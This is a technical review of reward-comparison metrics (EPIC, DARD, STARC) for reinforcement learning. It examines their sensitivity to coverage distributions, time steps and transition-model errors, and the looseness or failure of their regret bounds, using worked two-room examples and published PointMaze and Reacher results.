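The evidence that EPIC ranks the two rewards wrongly in Reacher is weak. With random coverage, the standard errors of the EPIC distances are 0.004 for Preferences and 0.011 for Regress, so the distances differ by about one and a half standard errors if the estimates are independent. With expert coverage, they differ by less than one. EPIC's failure to distinguish a good reward from a bad one is still serious, but it didn't reliably rank the bad one as better. DARD's gaps in Reacher are between three and five standard errors.

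Very few reward models carry the conclusion. Ground truth, Shaping and Feasibility are all equivalent in the environment as it stands, and Regress OOD is only a control. That leaves Regress and Preferences, one pair in each environment, and the two distances rank that pair differently only in Reacher. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls DARD "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC, which is a lot to conclude from one pair. (Wulfe and colleagues also tried 128 random rewards in Reacher, but reported only DARD for them.)

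The plain Pearson distance, with no canonicalization, also ranks the pair correctly in three of the four cases. In Reacher with expert coverage, it gives 0.112 for Regress and 0.136 for Preferences. The exception is Reacher with random coverage, where it gives 0.371 for Regress and 0.370 for Preferences. But both models learned from data with the same shaping, so leaving the shaping in affected their distances about equally. Comparing a shaped reward with an unshaped one would have been a harder test.

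The size of a DARD distance is also hard to interpret. With random coverage in Reacher, a gap of 0.014 separates Regress from Preferences and corresponds to a loss of about 50 in policy return. A larger gap, 0.019, separates Regress OOD from Regress, but the policies trained on those two rewards are about equally good. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this second gap to DARD's slightly out-of-distribution transitions. If so, the error from the last average is as big as the difference the metric has to detect.

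Return isn't a perfect measure either. In Bouncing Balls, the policy trained on the true reward gets the lowest return of all. The shaped reward guides the agent towards the goal, while the true reward gives no signal until the agent arrives. Policies trained for the same number of steps therefore reach different returns, which a distance that ignores shaping can't predict.

### Small time steps

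DARD works badly where all the transitions available to an agent have nearly the same reward. To see why, take a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state. Both formulas then become short:

- EPIC gives γ(r(s') − E[r(S)]), where S is any state in the environment.
- DARD gives γ(r(s') − E[r(S')]), where S' is a state that could have followed s.

EPIC compares the state the agent reached with an average state, while DARD compares it with the alternatives one step away. If the steps are short, those alternatives are almost identical and their rewards nearly cancel. Errors in a learned reward can vary from one state to the next, so they may not cancel.

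Suppose an agent moves along a 10-metre track, one centimetre forward or back at a time, and its reward is minus its distance from the goal in metres. A learned reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, independent from one position to the next. The reward varies by 10 over the whole track, so the errors are relatively small and the EPIC distance is only about 0.003. DARD's transformation reduces the true reward to plus or minus 0.01 (times γ), which is smaller than the errors, so the DARD distance is about 0.46. With five-centimetre steps, it falls to about 0.14. A neural network's errors are usually similar at neighbouring states, which would reduce the effect.

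Wulfe and colleagues found the same pattern in PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. With random coverage, the distance between a regressed reward and the true one was 0.195 under DARD and 0.0148 under EPIC. When they made the time steps five times longer, the distances were 0.0163 and 0.0063. With expert coverage, the longer steps reduced the DARD distance from 0.480 to 0.048.

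Wulfe and colleagues count the original result as a failure of DARD, and the drop with longer steps supports their explanation. But EPIC's small distance may not have been the better answer. The policy trained on the regressed reward scored −8.02, against −4.73 for the true reward, so the learned reward had real faults. They also tested only one learned reward, so the result can't show whether either distance ranks rewards correctly.

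This weakness also limits how far the Reacher result generalizes. Wulfe and colleagues lengthened Reacher's standard time steps and added a bonus for reaching the target so that nearby transitions would have clearly different rewards. They recommend DARD only for environments where this is true at least in some places. Many robotics tasks have fast control and a smooth reward for getting closer to a goal, so they don't qualify without similar changes.

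### Errors in the transition model

Few people have an exact simulator of the environment they care about. Even in Bouncing Balls, the model that Wulfe and colleagues treated as the true one kept the other balls at a constant velocity, but the balls actually accelerate slightly at random.

If two rewards differ only by scaling and shaping on all transitions, including impossible ones, an inaccurate transition model does no harm, because the shaping terms cancel for any T. For other pairs, errors in the model can make equivalent rewards look different or different rewards look equivalent.

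A false difference arises when the model predicts transitions that can't happen. For example, if the two rooms have their original actions and the door never sticks, DARD with the correct dynamics puts the go-left reward at distance 0 from the earlier reward that gives 20 for trying to leave Right and failing. If a learned transition model wrongly assigns the door a 20% chance of sticking, the distance becomes 0.52, even with coverage limited to real transitions.

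DARD can falsely match two rewards when the transition model leaves out transitions that do happen. In an example from Wulfe and colleagues, a transition model for driving may never predict a collision because collisions are rare, and DARD may then treat two rewards as equivalent even though they disagree about collisions. The coverage distribution offers some protection because the formula directly includes the reward of each transition in it, so the distance will reflect the disagreement if the dataset contains collisions. But developers will often train the transition model and compute the distance on the same driving logs, and an event missing from those logs will be missing from both the model's predictions and the coverage distribution.

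When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the given transition models with neural networks, most distances barely changed. With random coverage, for instance, the distance for Regress went from 0.028 to 0.029 in Bouncing Balls and from 0.050 to 0.047 in Reacher. Prediction was easy because both environments are fairly simple and DARD needs predictions only one step ahead, so errors don't build up.

The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where Regress fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and Preferences from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the tip of the arm near the target, so the reward depends mostly on whether the tip is just inside or just outside the zone that earns the bonus. The network tended to predict movements that were too large, which put the tip clearly outside the zone. Rewards are easier to learn there, so the learned rewards looked better than they were. The ranking did not change,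 but this kind of error is worrying in a safety check because it hides faults.

### If the dynamics change

DARD loses EPIC's robustness to changes in the dynamics. While the door works, DARD assigns a distance of 0 to the reward that gives 20 for getting stuck, so the distance does not reflect the regret that follows if the door starts to stick.

Someone who knows that the door now sticks one time in five can recompute DARD with the new dynamics. With equal weight on each room and action, the distance is then 0.65. This is enough for rewards written as formulas, but a learned reward's output for a stuck door remains unreliable until someone collects data from the changed environment.

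## How the answer depends on the coverage distribution

EPIC and DARD both compare rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user has to choose. The same two rewards can be almost identical under one distribution and far apart under another. The choice matters most when a learned reward is wrong only on transitions that the distribution rarely samples, because an agent trained on that reward may take those transitions.

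### The three distributions

A user of EPIC chooses the coverage distribution, which determines how much a disagreement on each transition counts. The user also chooses the state and action distributions for the averages inside C, and these determine what shaping C adds to a reward.

Gleave and colleagues usually collect transitions by running a policy, then use that data for both the correlation and the averages. The averages use the marginals, which are the frequencies of states and actions in the data. This is convenient, but a state that the policy rarely visits has less weight in both calculations.

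In the two-room example, a learned reward might match the true go-left reward except that it gives 3 instead of −1 for staying in Right. An agent trained on it goes to Right and stays there. If it starts in Left, its regret is 20, the worst possible. The table shows the EPIC distance between the two rewards when the coverage comes from a policy that goes right with a fixed probability in both rooms.

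| Probability of going right | Averages use the marginals | Averages are uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The rewards and the regret are the same in every row. With the marginals, the distance is roughly the square root of the probability of going right, so a policy that goes right rarely enough can make it arbitrarily small. Uniform averages help because they give the 3 a weight of 1/4 in the average out of Right, instead of 1/10,000 in the last row.

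The choice of coverage distribution also affects the theory. If this distribution draws the state, action and next state independently from the distributions used in canonicalization, every canonicalized reward averages zero. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC then equals half the L2 distance between the canonicalized rewards, after each is divided by its norm. Transitions from a real policy generally don't meet these conditions, and independent draws include impossible transitions.

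### How much one reward can matter

Gleave and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 gives the effect of a single reward on canonicalization. Suppose the reward for one transition (x, u, x') rises by λ. The correction that C adds to the raw reward then changes by at most

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x'),

where D_S and D_A are the probabilities under the state and action distributions. Some transition always reaches this maximum if there are at least two states.

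For example, if the reward for (Right, go left, Right) rises by 20, the largest change in the correction under uniform distributions is 20 × 1.45 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.25. If the state distribution instead gives Right a probability of 1%, the largest change is 20 × 1.009 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.10.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that the state and action distributions should be broad, so that no single transition has much influence. In a 10 × 10 grid with four actions and uniform distributions, the same error of 20 would change the correction by at most 0.05. Broad distributions protect against isolated errors, but a learned reward can be wrong on nearly all the impossible transitions at once, and the small effects then add up.

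The opposite problem is that a state can have no influence on the distance. If neither the state distribution nor the coverage distribution includes a state, the calculation never uses the rewards for entering or leaving it, so those rewards could take any values without changing the distance.

Broadening the state distribution alone may not fix this. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula for C becomes

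C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a) + γE[R(s', A)] − E[R(s, A)] − γE[R(S, A)].

The state distribution appears only in the last term, a constant that does not affect the correlation. An error in one state therefore affects the distance only if the coverage distribution includes transitions into or out of that state.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested how much coverage matters in PointMaze, using transitions from three sources:

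- A random policy, which spreads out but seldom gets far.
- An expert policy, trained on the true reward, which stays close to the direct path.
- A mixture, which switches between the random and expert policies with probability 0.05 at each step.

They compared four learned rewards with the true one. One was learned by regression on reward labels, one from preferences between short trajectories, and two by AIRL, with a reward model that used either the state alone or the state and action. They then trained new policies on every reward, with nine random seeds each, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Mirage, in the last row, is a hand-made reward described below.

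| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
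| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distances from the true reward to the four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and their ranking stayed the same. NPEC, the baseline that searches for the nearest equivalent reward, was much less stable. Its distance from the true reward to the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times its distance to the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as large under expert coverage. For EPIC, the same ratio fell from about 8 to about 5.

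Some of NPEC's instability was probably optimization error rather than sensitivity to coverage. Gleave and colleagues ran NPEC's search with only three seeds, and under expert coverage the 95% confidence interval for one AIRL reward was 0.72 to 4.38, although the exact distance can't exceed 1.

The ranking was also easy to preserve, because two of the rewards were good and two were bad, with a wide gap between the pairs. When Wulfe and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the EPIC distance for their regression reward was 0.015 under random coverage and 0.034 under expert coverage, more than twice as large. They also couldn't exactly reproduce the returns of policies trained on learned rewards. Together, these results suggest that coverage can easily change an EPIC distance by a factor of two, which won't make a good reward look useless but could reverse the order of two good ones.

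### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to make these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. The mirage is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and off the expert's route.

Under random coverage, Mirage has a distance of 0.017, which makes it look better than any learned reward. Under expert coverage, its distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage score −30.4 in the original maze, about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

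The mixture gives a distance of 0.397, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward. The expert takes the agent round the wall, and the random policy then makes it wander off the route, sometimes towards the mirage. This is a good reason to mix policies, but the result depends on where the mirage is. If the mirage were somewhere the two policies rarely reach even in combination, the distance would have stayed small.

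The mixture also requires an expert. In PointMaze, the expert was a policy trained on the true reward, which is only possible when that reward is available. Human demonstrations could be used instead if people can perform the task.

Under random coverage, the only warning sign was the wide 95% interval for Mirage's distance, which ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. An interval this wide can mean that a few rare transitions account for most of the difference. Under expert coverage, the whole interval was below 0.0001, so the estimate gave no reason to look further.

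### Deliberately bad coverage

Gleave and colleagues also tried four unsuitable coverage distributions. "Shuffled" (σ in their paper) takes states, actions and next states from the random policy's data but draws each independently. "Ind" draws every component of the two states from a normal distribution, which gives physically impossible transitions. "Jail" confines a random policy to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away. The fourth distribution comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

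| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

The shuffled data have the same state and action frequencies as the random policy's data but include impossible transitions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those transitions. The distance for the regression reward rises from 0.036 to 0.128, while the AIRL distances barely change. The L2 formula requires independent draws like those in the shuffled data, even though here they make a good reward look over three times as far from the true one.

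Under Ind, the four learned rewards keep their order, but the gaps between them are much smaller. The state-only AIRL reward is 1.25 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is, compared with about 8 times under random coverage. Using Ind also fails to expose Mirage as a bad reward, even though Ind is the broadest distribution, probably because hardly any of the randomly drawn states fall near the mirage.

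Jail causes the worst errors among the learned rewards. It ranks the regression reward third of four, behind an AIRL reward whose policies fail. The wrong-corner policy also changes the order, but only by swapping the two AIRL rewards, neither of which is any use. (Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of these distributions, but their own figures show both changes.)

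Broad coverage therefore isn't enough. In a large environment, a distribution spread over every combination of states puts most of its weight on impossible transitions and may put almost none on the few states where a reward is dangerously wrong. A distribution taken from a sensible policy avoids impossible transitions but leaves out the states that only a badly trained agent would visit. Gleave and colleagues sensibly advise covering plausible transitions broadly, but the user still has to guess which plausible states matter.

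### Whether every black-box test has this limit

Gleave and colleagues reply that any black-box method, including the rollout method, is predictive only on transitions visited during testing. Nobody can detect a wrong reward near the mirage without querying the reward model there or looking inside it.

But tests differ in which transitions they visit. In the rollout method, training pushes the agent towards states that the learned reward overrates. In PointMaze, this clearly exposed Mirage, with a 95% interval of −32.0 to −28.4 for the return. A fixed coverage distribution doesn't seek out overrated states in this way, so the reply is true but doesn't make EPIC and rollouts equivalent tests.

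The same problem affects ordinary test error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow large regret. In the two rooms, EPIC with marginals also has this problem, because a policy that goes right rarely enough brings the distance below any threshold while the regret stays at 20.

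One remedy is to add transitions from a policy trained on the learned reward. If half the coverage in the two rooms comes from the policy that goes right 1% of the time, and half from a policy that goes right 99% of the time, as an agent trained on the faulty reward would, the EPIC distance, again computed with marginals, rises from 0.10 to 0.99.

But this requires training a policy, which EPIC was meant to avoid, and the policy's return under the true reward would already show that something is wrong. And if training fails to find an overrated state, neither the return nor the added coverage will reveal the error, though a better optimizer may find that state later.

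Narrow coverage distributions are still used. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applied EPIC to rewards written by language models, using transitions from policies that were already competent at each task. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods produced rewards that were on average about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four simulated locomotion and control tasks, so a smaller distance did not predict a better score.

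Coverage may explain this result, since a competent policy's transitions contain little information about rewards in states it avoids. But a reward can also differ from the reference and still be easier to learn from, and the result doesn't separate the two effects.

### Coverage in DARD and STARC

DARD avoids most impossible transitions, so a user can broaden its coverage without giving those transitions as much weight in the averages. The coverage must still include the right states. Wulfe and colleagues describe DARD as sensitive to coverage because the transitions it uses are close to the sampled ones. In Reacher, for example, the distance for their regression reward was almost four times as large under expert coverage as under random coverage.

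DARD uses rewards slightly beyond the sampled transitions, because it averages over actions that the coverage policy may never take. In the two rooms, when the coverage policy goes right 1% of the time and the averages weight both actions equally, DARD gives the faulty reward a distance of 0.68, while EPIC gives 0.10 with marginals and 0.38 with uniform averages. But an agent in the two rooms can reach any state in one step. In a maze, a mirage dozens of steps from the nearest sampled transition would not affect the DARD distance.

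STARC avoids the problem in environments small enough for an exact calculation. It compares the rewards over all states and actions instead of a sample, so every reachable state is included. It also replaces each reward with its expected value under the dynamics, so rewards on impossible transitions have no effect.

In large environments, Skalse and colleagues estimate the distance from sampled transitions, so the user again has to choose a sampling distribution. One version of STARC adjusts each reward using the expected return of a fixed policy from the current and next states. Rewards many steps ahead can therefore affect the distance, but only in proportion to how often and how soon the fixed policy reaches them. With a random policy in PointMaze, Mirage's extra reward would contribute very little unless the sampled transitions included states near the mirage.

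## What EPIC and DARD guarantee about regret

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC that gets larger as coverage gets worse, so it is consistent with the previous section's two-room example, where poor coverage gave a harmful reward a small EPIC distance. But the bound is very loose even with good coverage. Another major weakness is that it limits regret relative to the size of the true reward, not the range of returns an agent can achieve.

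### EPIC's regret bound

Theorem 4.9 of Gleave and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. Let R be the true reward and D its EPIC distance from another reward. An agent that follows an optimal policy for the other reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions optimal policies make. The theorem requires that, at every time step, a policy optimal for either reward makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it. If the coverage distribution gives a transition a probability of 1%, and an optimal policy is certain to make that transition at some step, K must be at least 100. If the coverage distribution gives that transition zero probability, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

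In the previous section's example, the faulty reward gives 3 for staying in Right, and the coverage policy goes right 1% of the time. Staying in Right has a coverage probability of 1/10,000, but an agent trained on the faulty reward does it at every step once it gets there. K is therefore at least 10,000, so the small distance of 0.10 doesn't guarantee a useful limit on regret.

The proof starts with two reward functions that differ by d on average over the coverage distribution. At each step, every transition is at most K times as likely under an optimal policy as under the coverage distribution, so the policy's expected rewards under the two functions differ by at most Kd. Over a discounted run, the difference is at most Kd/(1 − γ). Regret compares two policies, so its bound is twice as large, 2Kd/(1 − γ).

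Gleave and colleagues apply this result to the rewards after canonicalizing them and dividing each by its root mean square, the square root of its average squared value. These standardized rewards differ by at most 2D on average, so the regret in standardized units is at most 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting the regret back to the original units multiplies it by the root mean square of the canonicalized true reward. C adds three averages to R, none with a larger root mean square than R, so this factor is at most 4‖R‖₂, which gives the bound of 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ).

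It also shows that ‖R‖₂ in the theorem is a root mean square, not the square root of the sum of squares. For 4,096 transitions with rewards of 1 or −1, the root mean square is 1 and the square root of the sum is 64.

### How loose the bound is

In an environment with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, with uniform coverage over all 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions, K can be as large as 4,096. It reaches that value whenever an optimal policy is certain to make a particular transition at some step. The bound then multiplies ‖R‖₂D by 16 × 4,096/0.05, or about 1.3 million.

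Regret in this environment can never exceed 40 times the largest reward. If all the rewards have the same magnitude, the theorem gives a tighter bound only when the EPIC distance is below about 0.00003. Gleave and colleagues estimated a larger distance than that, 0.00004 to 0.00006, between the true reward and itself in PointMaze, even though the exact distance is 0. The threshold is highest, at about 0.002, for a reward that is zero on every transition but one, because its root mean square is only 1/64 of its largest value.

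In the two rooms with uniform coverage, K is 8 and the multiplier is 1,280. For the go-left reward and its negative, the theorem gives an upper bound of 905 on the regret, while the actual regret is 20.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that someone could study one reward model with interpretability tools and extend some guarantees to other models a small EPIC distance away. With multipliers this large, those guarantees would be empty unless the models were almost identical.

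The theorem is more useful as a qualitative result. It shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, whichever of the two rewards is the true one. It also holds for any dynamics and any starting distribution, as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. Under uniform coverage, K never exceeds the number of transitions, even in an unseen environment, which is a guarantee that rollouts in a training environment can't provide.

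Continuous environments need a different argument, because an optimal policy may follow a path so thin that the coverage distribution gives it zero probability. Changing the rewards along that path would then leave the EPIC distance unchanged. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards change at no more than a fixed rate between neighbouring transitions. Their bound for continuous environments has an extra term that depends on how far the optimal policies' transitions are from the coverage distribution, and this term doesn't shrink with the EPIC distance. They prove separately that regret goes to zero with the distance if coverage has a density above some positive minimum everywhere, but they don't show how fast.

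### Which coverage distributions the proof allows

The statement of Theorem 4.9 allows any coverage distribution with a finite K, but the proof works for only some of them. It assumes that the canonicalized rewards average zero over the coverage distribution and that the averages inside C are no larger than ‖R‖₂. Both assumptions require the coverage distribution to draw the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions that C uses. Skalse and colleagues refer to this problem when they warn that separate distributions break some of EPIC's theoretical results. They add that the EPIC paper leaves the requirement "somewhat ambiguous".

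It isn't just a technicality, because the stated bound can fail without it. Suppose two rewards for the two rooms, R₁ and R₂, differ only in the sign of their rewards for possible transitions:

- R₁ gives 0.01 for going left and −0.01 for going right.
- R₂ gives −0.01 for going left and 0.01 for going right.
- On impossible transitions, both give 1 if the agent starts in Left and −1 if it starts in Right.

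If coverage is uniform over the four possible transitions and the distributions inside C stay uniform, K is 4 and the EPIC distance is about 0.011. The root mean square of R₁ over the coverage distribution is 0.01, so the formula limits the regret to 16 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.011/0.1, or about 0.07. But an agent trained on R₂ always goes right, and its regret under R₁ is 0.2.

The rewards of 1 and −1 cause the failure. The coverage distribution never samples them, so they don't count towards ‖R₁‖₂, but they still affect the canonicalized reward because the averages in C include them.

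The proof can be repaired by subtracting the mean from each canonicalized reward, which the Pearson distance already does. The earlier steps then work for any coverage distribution, and regret is at most 4KσD/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the canonicalized true reward over the coverage distribution. In this example, the repaired bound is about 1.2, which is well above 0.2.

The original requirement that the parts of a transition be drawn independently conflicts with how people use EPIC. Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution because this makes K smaller, but their proof doesn't cover that choice or the rollout transitions they used for their main PointMaze results. Of the distributions they tried there, only two of the deliberately bad ones, "Shuffled" and "Ind", meet the requirement.

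### What regret should be divided by

Theorem 4.9 measures regret relative to the size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues instead use range-normalized regret to define two properties of a distance.

Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under R₁ and R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

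J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The condition on J₂ means someone optimizing R₂ would be willing to move from π₁ to π₂. The left side is how much that move lowers the return under R₁.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

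A small value of a sound distance rules out large regret, and a large value of a complete distance means that large regret is possible. A complete distance must also be zero if neither reward ranks any policy above another.

U and L can depend on the environment, but they must be the same for all rewards. A distance can therefore be sound even if its bound is very loose. A U of 1.3 million would suffice, so EPIC's huge multiplier does not by itself make it unsound.

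Skalse and colleagues argue that an agent's loss should be judged as a share of what it could have gained. If the regret is ε and the range of returns is barely more than ε, the agent has done about as badly as possible, however large the individual rewards are. They also object that absolute regret depends on the scale of the reward. It does, but this doesn't count against Theorem 4.9, because ‖R‖₂ grows with the scale too.

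A better objection to ‖R‖₂ is that shaping changes it. The shaped go-left reward from the first section has a root mean square of 6.4, compared with 0.71 for the original. The bound is therefore nine times as large for a reward that ranks all policies the same way. Measuring the reward's size after canonicalization, as the repaired bound does, would solve this. But the canonicalized reward still includes rewards on impossible transitions and differences between next states that average out over the dynamics. These can make the reward large without affecting the range of returns.

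Size has the advantage of not depending on the dynamics. A developer who doesn't yet know where a reward will be used can work out its size but not its range of returns, and EPIC was designed for such developers. Once the environment is known, the range is clearly the better choice. The criticism in *STARC* comes partly from Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper.

The two choices lead to opposite conclusions about EPIC. Skalse and colleagues prove that a bound proportional to ‖R₁‖₂ holds under any dynamics for every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), not just for optimal policies. This broader bound is useful because training often stops short of the optimum. They also prove that EPIC is unsound under all dynamics.

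### A small EPIC distance with the worst possible regret

The two rooms are enough to show that EPIC is unsound. Let δ be a small positive number, and define R₁ and R₂ as follows:

| Transition | Possible? | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, land in Left | yes | δ | −δ |
| Go right, land in Right | yes | −δ | δ |
| Go left, land in Right | no | 1 | 1 |
| Go right, land in Left | no | −1 | −1 |

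The starting room makes no difference, so each row stands for two transitions. An agent trained on R₂ always goes right, which is the worst policy under R₁. Under R₁, always going left returns 10δ and always going right returns −10δ, so the regret and the range of returns are both 20δ. The range-normalized regret is therefore 1 for every δ.

With uniform distributions, each reward averages zero over the transitions out of each room, so C leaves both unchanged. Over all eight transitions, the two rewards have covariance (1 − δ²)/2, and each has variance (1 + δ²)/2. Their correlation is therefore (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²), and the EPIC distance is δ/√(1 + δ²).

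| δ | EPIC distance | Regret | Theorem 4.9's bound | Range-normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 20 | 905 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2 | 91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 1 |

EPIC is not sound, because soundness would require a constant U such that 1 ≤ U × δ/√(1 + δ²) for every δ, and the right side goes to zero as δ does. Theorem 4.9 still holds, since its bound of about 905δ is larger than the regret of 20δ. As δ shrinks, the rewards on impossible transitions keep ‖R₁‖₂ near 0.71, while the range of returns shrinks along with the regret.

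Restricting the coverage distribution to possible transitions solves the problem in this case, because R₁ and R₂ are then exact opposites on every sampled transition and the EPIC distance is 1.

It doesn't solve the problem in general. In the pair used above to test the proof, both rewards give 1 on impossible transitions from Left and −1 on those from Right. With δ = 0.1, the values on the possible transitions are:

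| Possible transition | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ after C | R₂ after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, go left, Left | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Left, go right, Right | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.05 | −0.85 |
| Right, go left, Left | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Right, go right, Right | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Both rewards average 0.5 over transitions out of Left and −0.5 over those out of Right. C uses these averages as a potential and adds the same large shaping term to both rewards. The shaped rewards have a correlation of about 0.975 over the possible transitions, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.11. The distance is roughly 1.1δ for small δ, so it again goes to zero as δ does, while the range-normalized regret stays at 1.

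These examples only work if both rewards agree on the impossible transitions. A learned reward usually won't agree with the true one there, and the disagreement tends to make the distance too large. But Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't need impossible transitions. They take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add to each a large term whose expected value is the same whatever the agent does.

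Random dynamics can supply such a term. Suppose each action is equally likely to land the agent in either room. R₁ and R₂ both give 1 for landing in the room that the action names and −1 for landing in the other. R₁ also adds δ for choosing "go left" and subtracts δ for choosing "go right", and R₂ does the reverse. All eight transitions are now possible, and they are equally likely if the agent starts in each room and takes each action equally often. The ±1 reward averages zero for both actions, so only the δ terms affect which policy is best. The EPIC distance is δ/√(1 + δ²), as before, and the range-normalized regret is 1.

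This kind of error could easily happen in practice. A learned reward for a trading agent might have the wrong sign on trading fees and still correlate almost perfectly with the agent's true profit, because market movements account for most of that profit. If the agent can't predict the market, fees are the only thing it controls, so it will learn to trade as often as possible.

Changing the norms or the final distance formula wouldn't help, because Skalse and colleagues prove the result for every metric of this type whose canonicalization removes shaping but not next-state redistribution. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur. In their tests on small random environments, EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.78 with regret.

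### A large EPIC distance with no regret

EPIC is also incomplete. Skalse and colleagues prove this with the kind of pair from the first section, in which two outcomes of a single action swap rewards. In the two rooms, R₁ gives 1 for going left from Left and landing in Left, and 0.5 for landing in Right instead. R₂ swaps the two numbers, and both rewards are zero for every other transition.

The two rewards rank all policies identically under any dynamics, so no policy that R₂ prefers can cause any regret under R₁.

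With uniform distributions, R₁ and R₂ both average 0.375 over transitions out of Left and 0 over those out of Right, so C adds the same correction to both. The swapped values therefore remain. The correlation is 0.74 and the EPIC distance is 0.36. Replacing 0.5 with a smaller positive number can raise the distance to nearly 0.77. In the original rooms, where the doors always work, limiting coverage to possible transitions reduces the distance from 0.36 to 0.17.

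Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and they argued that no reward distance could do so in arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so that all policies have the same expected return. The example works only for rewards that don't depend on the action. In the rooms with unreliable doors, the δ terms still make some policies better than others. But a reward of 1 for landing in Left and −1 for landing in Right is at distance 1 from its negative, although all policies in those rooms are equally good under either reward.

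A distance that took the dynamics into account could still be complete, because it could be zero in that environment. The swapped pair is a stronger objection to EPIC. The two rewards rank policies the same way under all dynamics, so not knowing the environment doesn't justify a nonzero distance between them.

Incompleteness is less dangerous than unsoundness. An incomplete metric can lead a developer to reject a good reward or spend time on a difference that doesn't matter, while an unsound metric can lead them to trust a harmful reward.

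### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. The proof for EPIC doesn't carry over because it requires canonicalization to shift every policy's return by the same amount, as shaping does. The last average in DARD's canonicalization depends on s and s' jointly, so it generally isn't a shaping term.

Skalse and colleagues also note that applying DARD's transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once, and that the transformed reward may not average to zero. It is therefore unclear whether DARD can be written as a distance between normalized rewards, as EPIC can. They worry that some pairs of rewards might have a bounded DARD distance but unbounded regret.

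The renamed-rooms example from the section on DARD confirms this worry. The true and learned rewards rank all policies identically, but their transformed versions have a correlation of −1. DARD's transformation is linear, so negating the true reward changes the correlation to 1. The DARD distance between the learned reward and the negated true reward is therefore 0, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. No regret bound that goes to zero with the distance can hold here, whether one divides regret by the range of returns or by the size of the reward.

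That example relies on the impossible transitions in DARD's last average, but DARD is also unsound in the rooms with unreliable doors, which have no impossible transitions. Both next states are equally likely under the true dynamics of those rooms, and EPIC with uniform distributions also draws them with equal probability, so both metrics give δ/√(1 + δ²). DARD uses the dynamics to choose which next states to average over when it removes shaping, but it doesn't average out the randomness in the sampled transition itself. In the original rooms, where the doors always work, DARD correctly gives a distance of 1 for both of the pairs that EPIC gets wrong.

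Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample to completeness with three states. The agent moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, whichever of its two actions it takes. Both rewards are zero on possible transitions. On impossible ones, R₁ gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R₂ does the reverse. No policy collects reward, so the distance should be zero, but with uniform coverage over all 18 transitions, the DARD distance is about 0.998.

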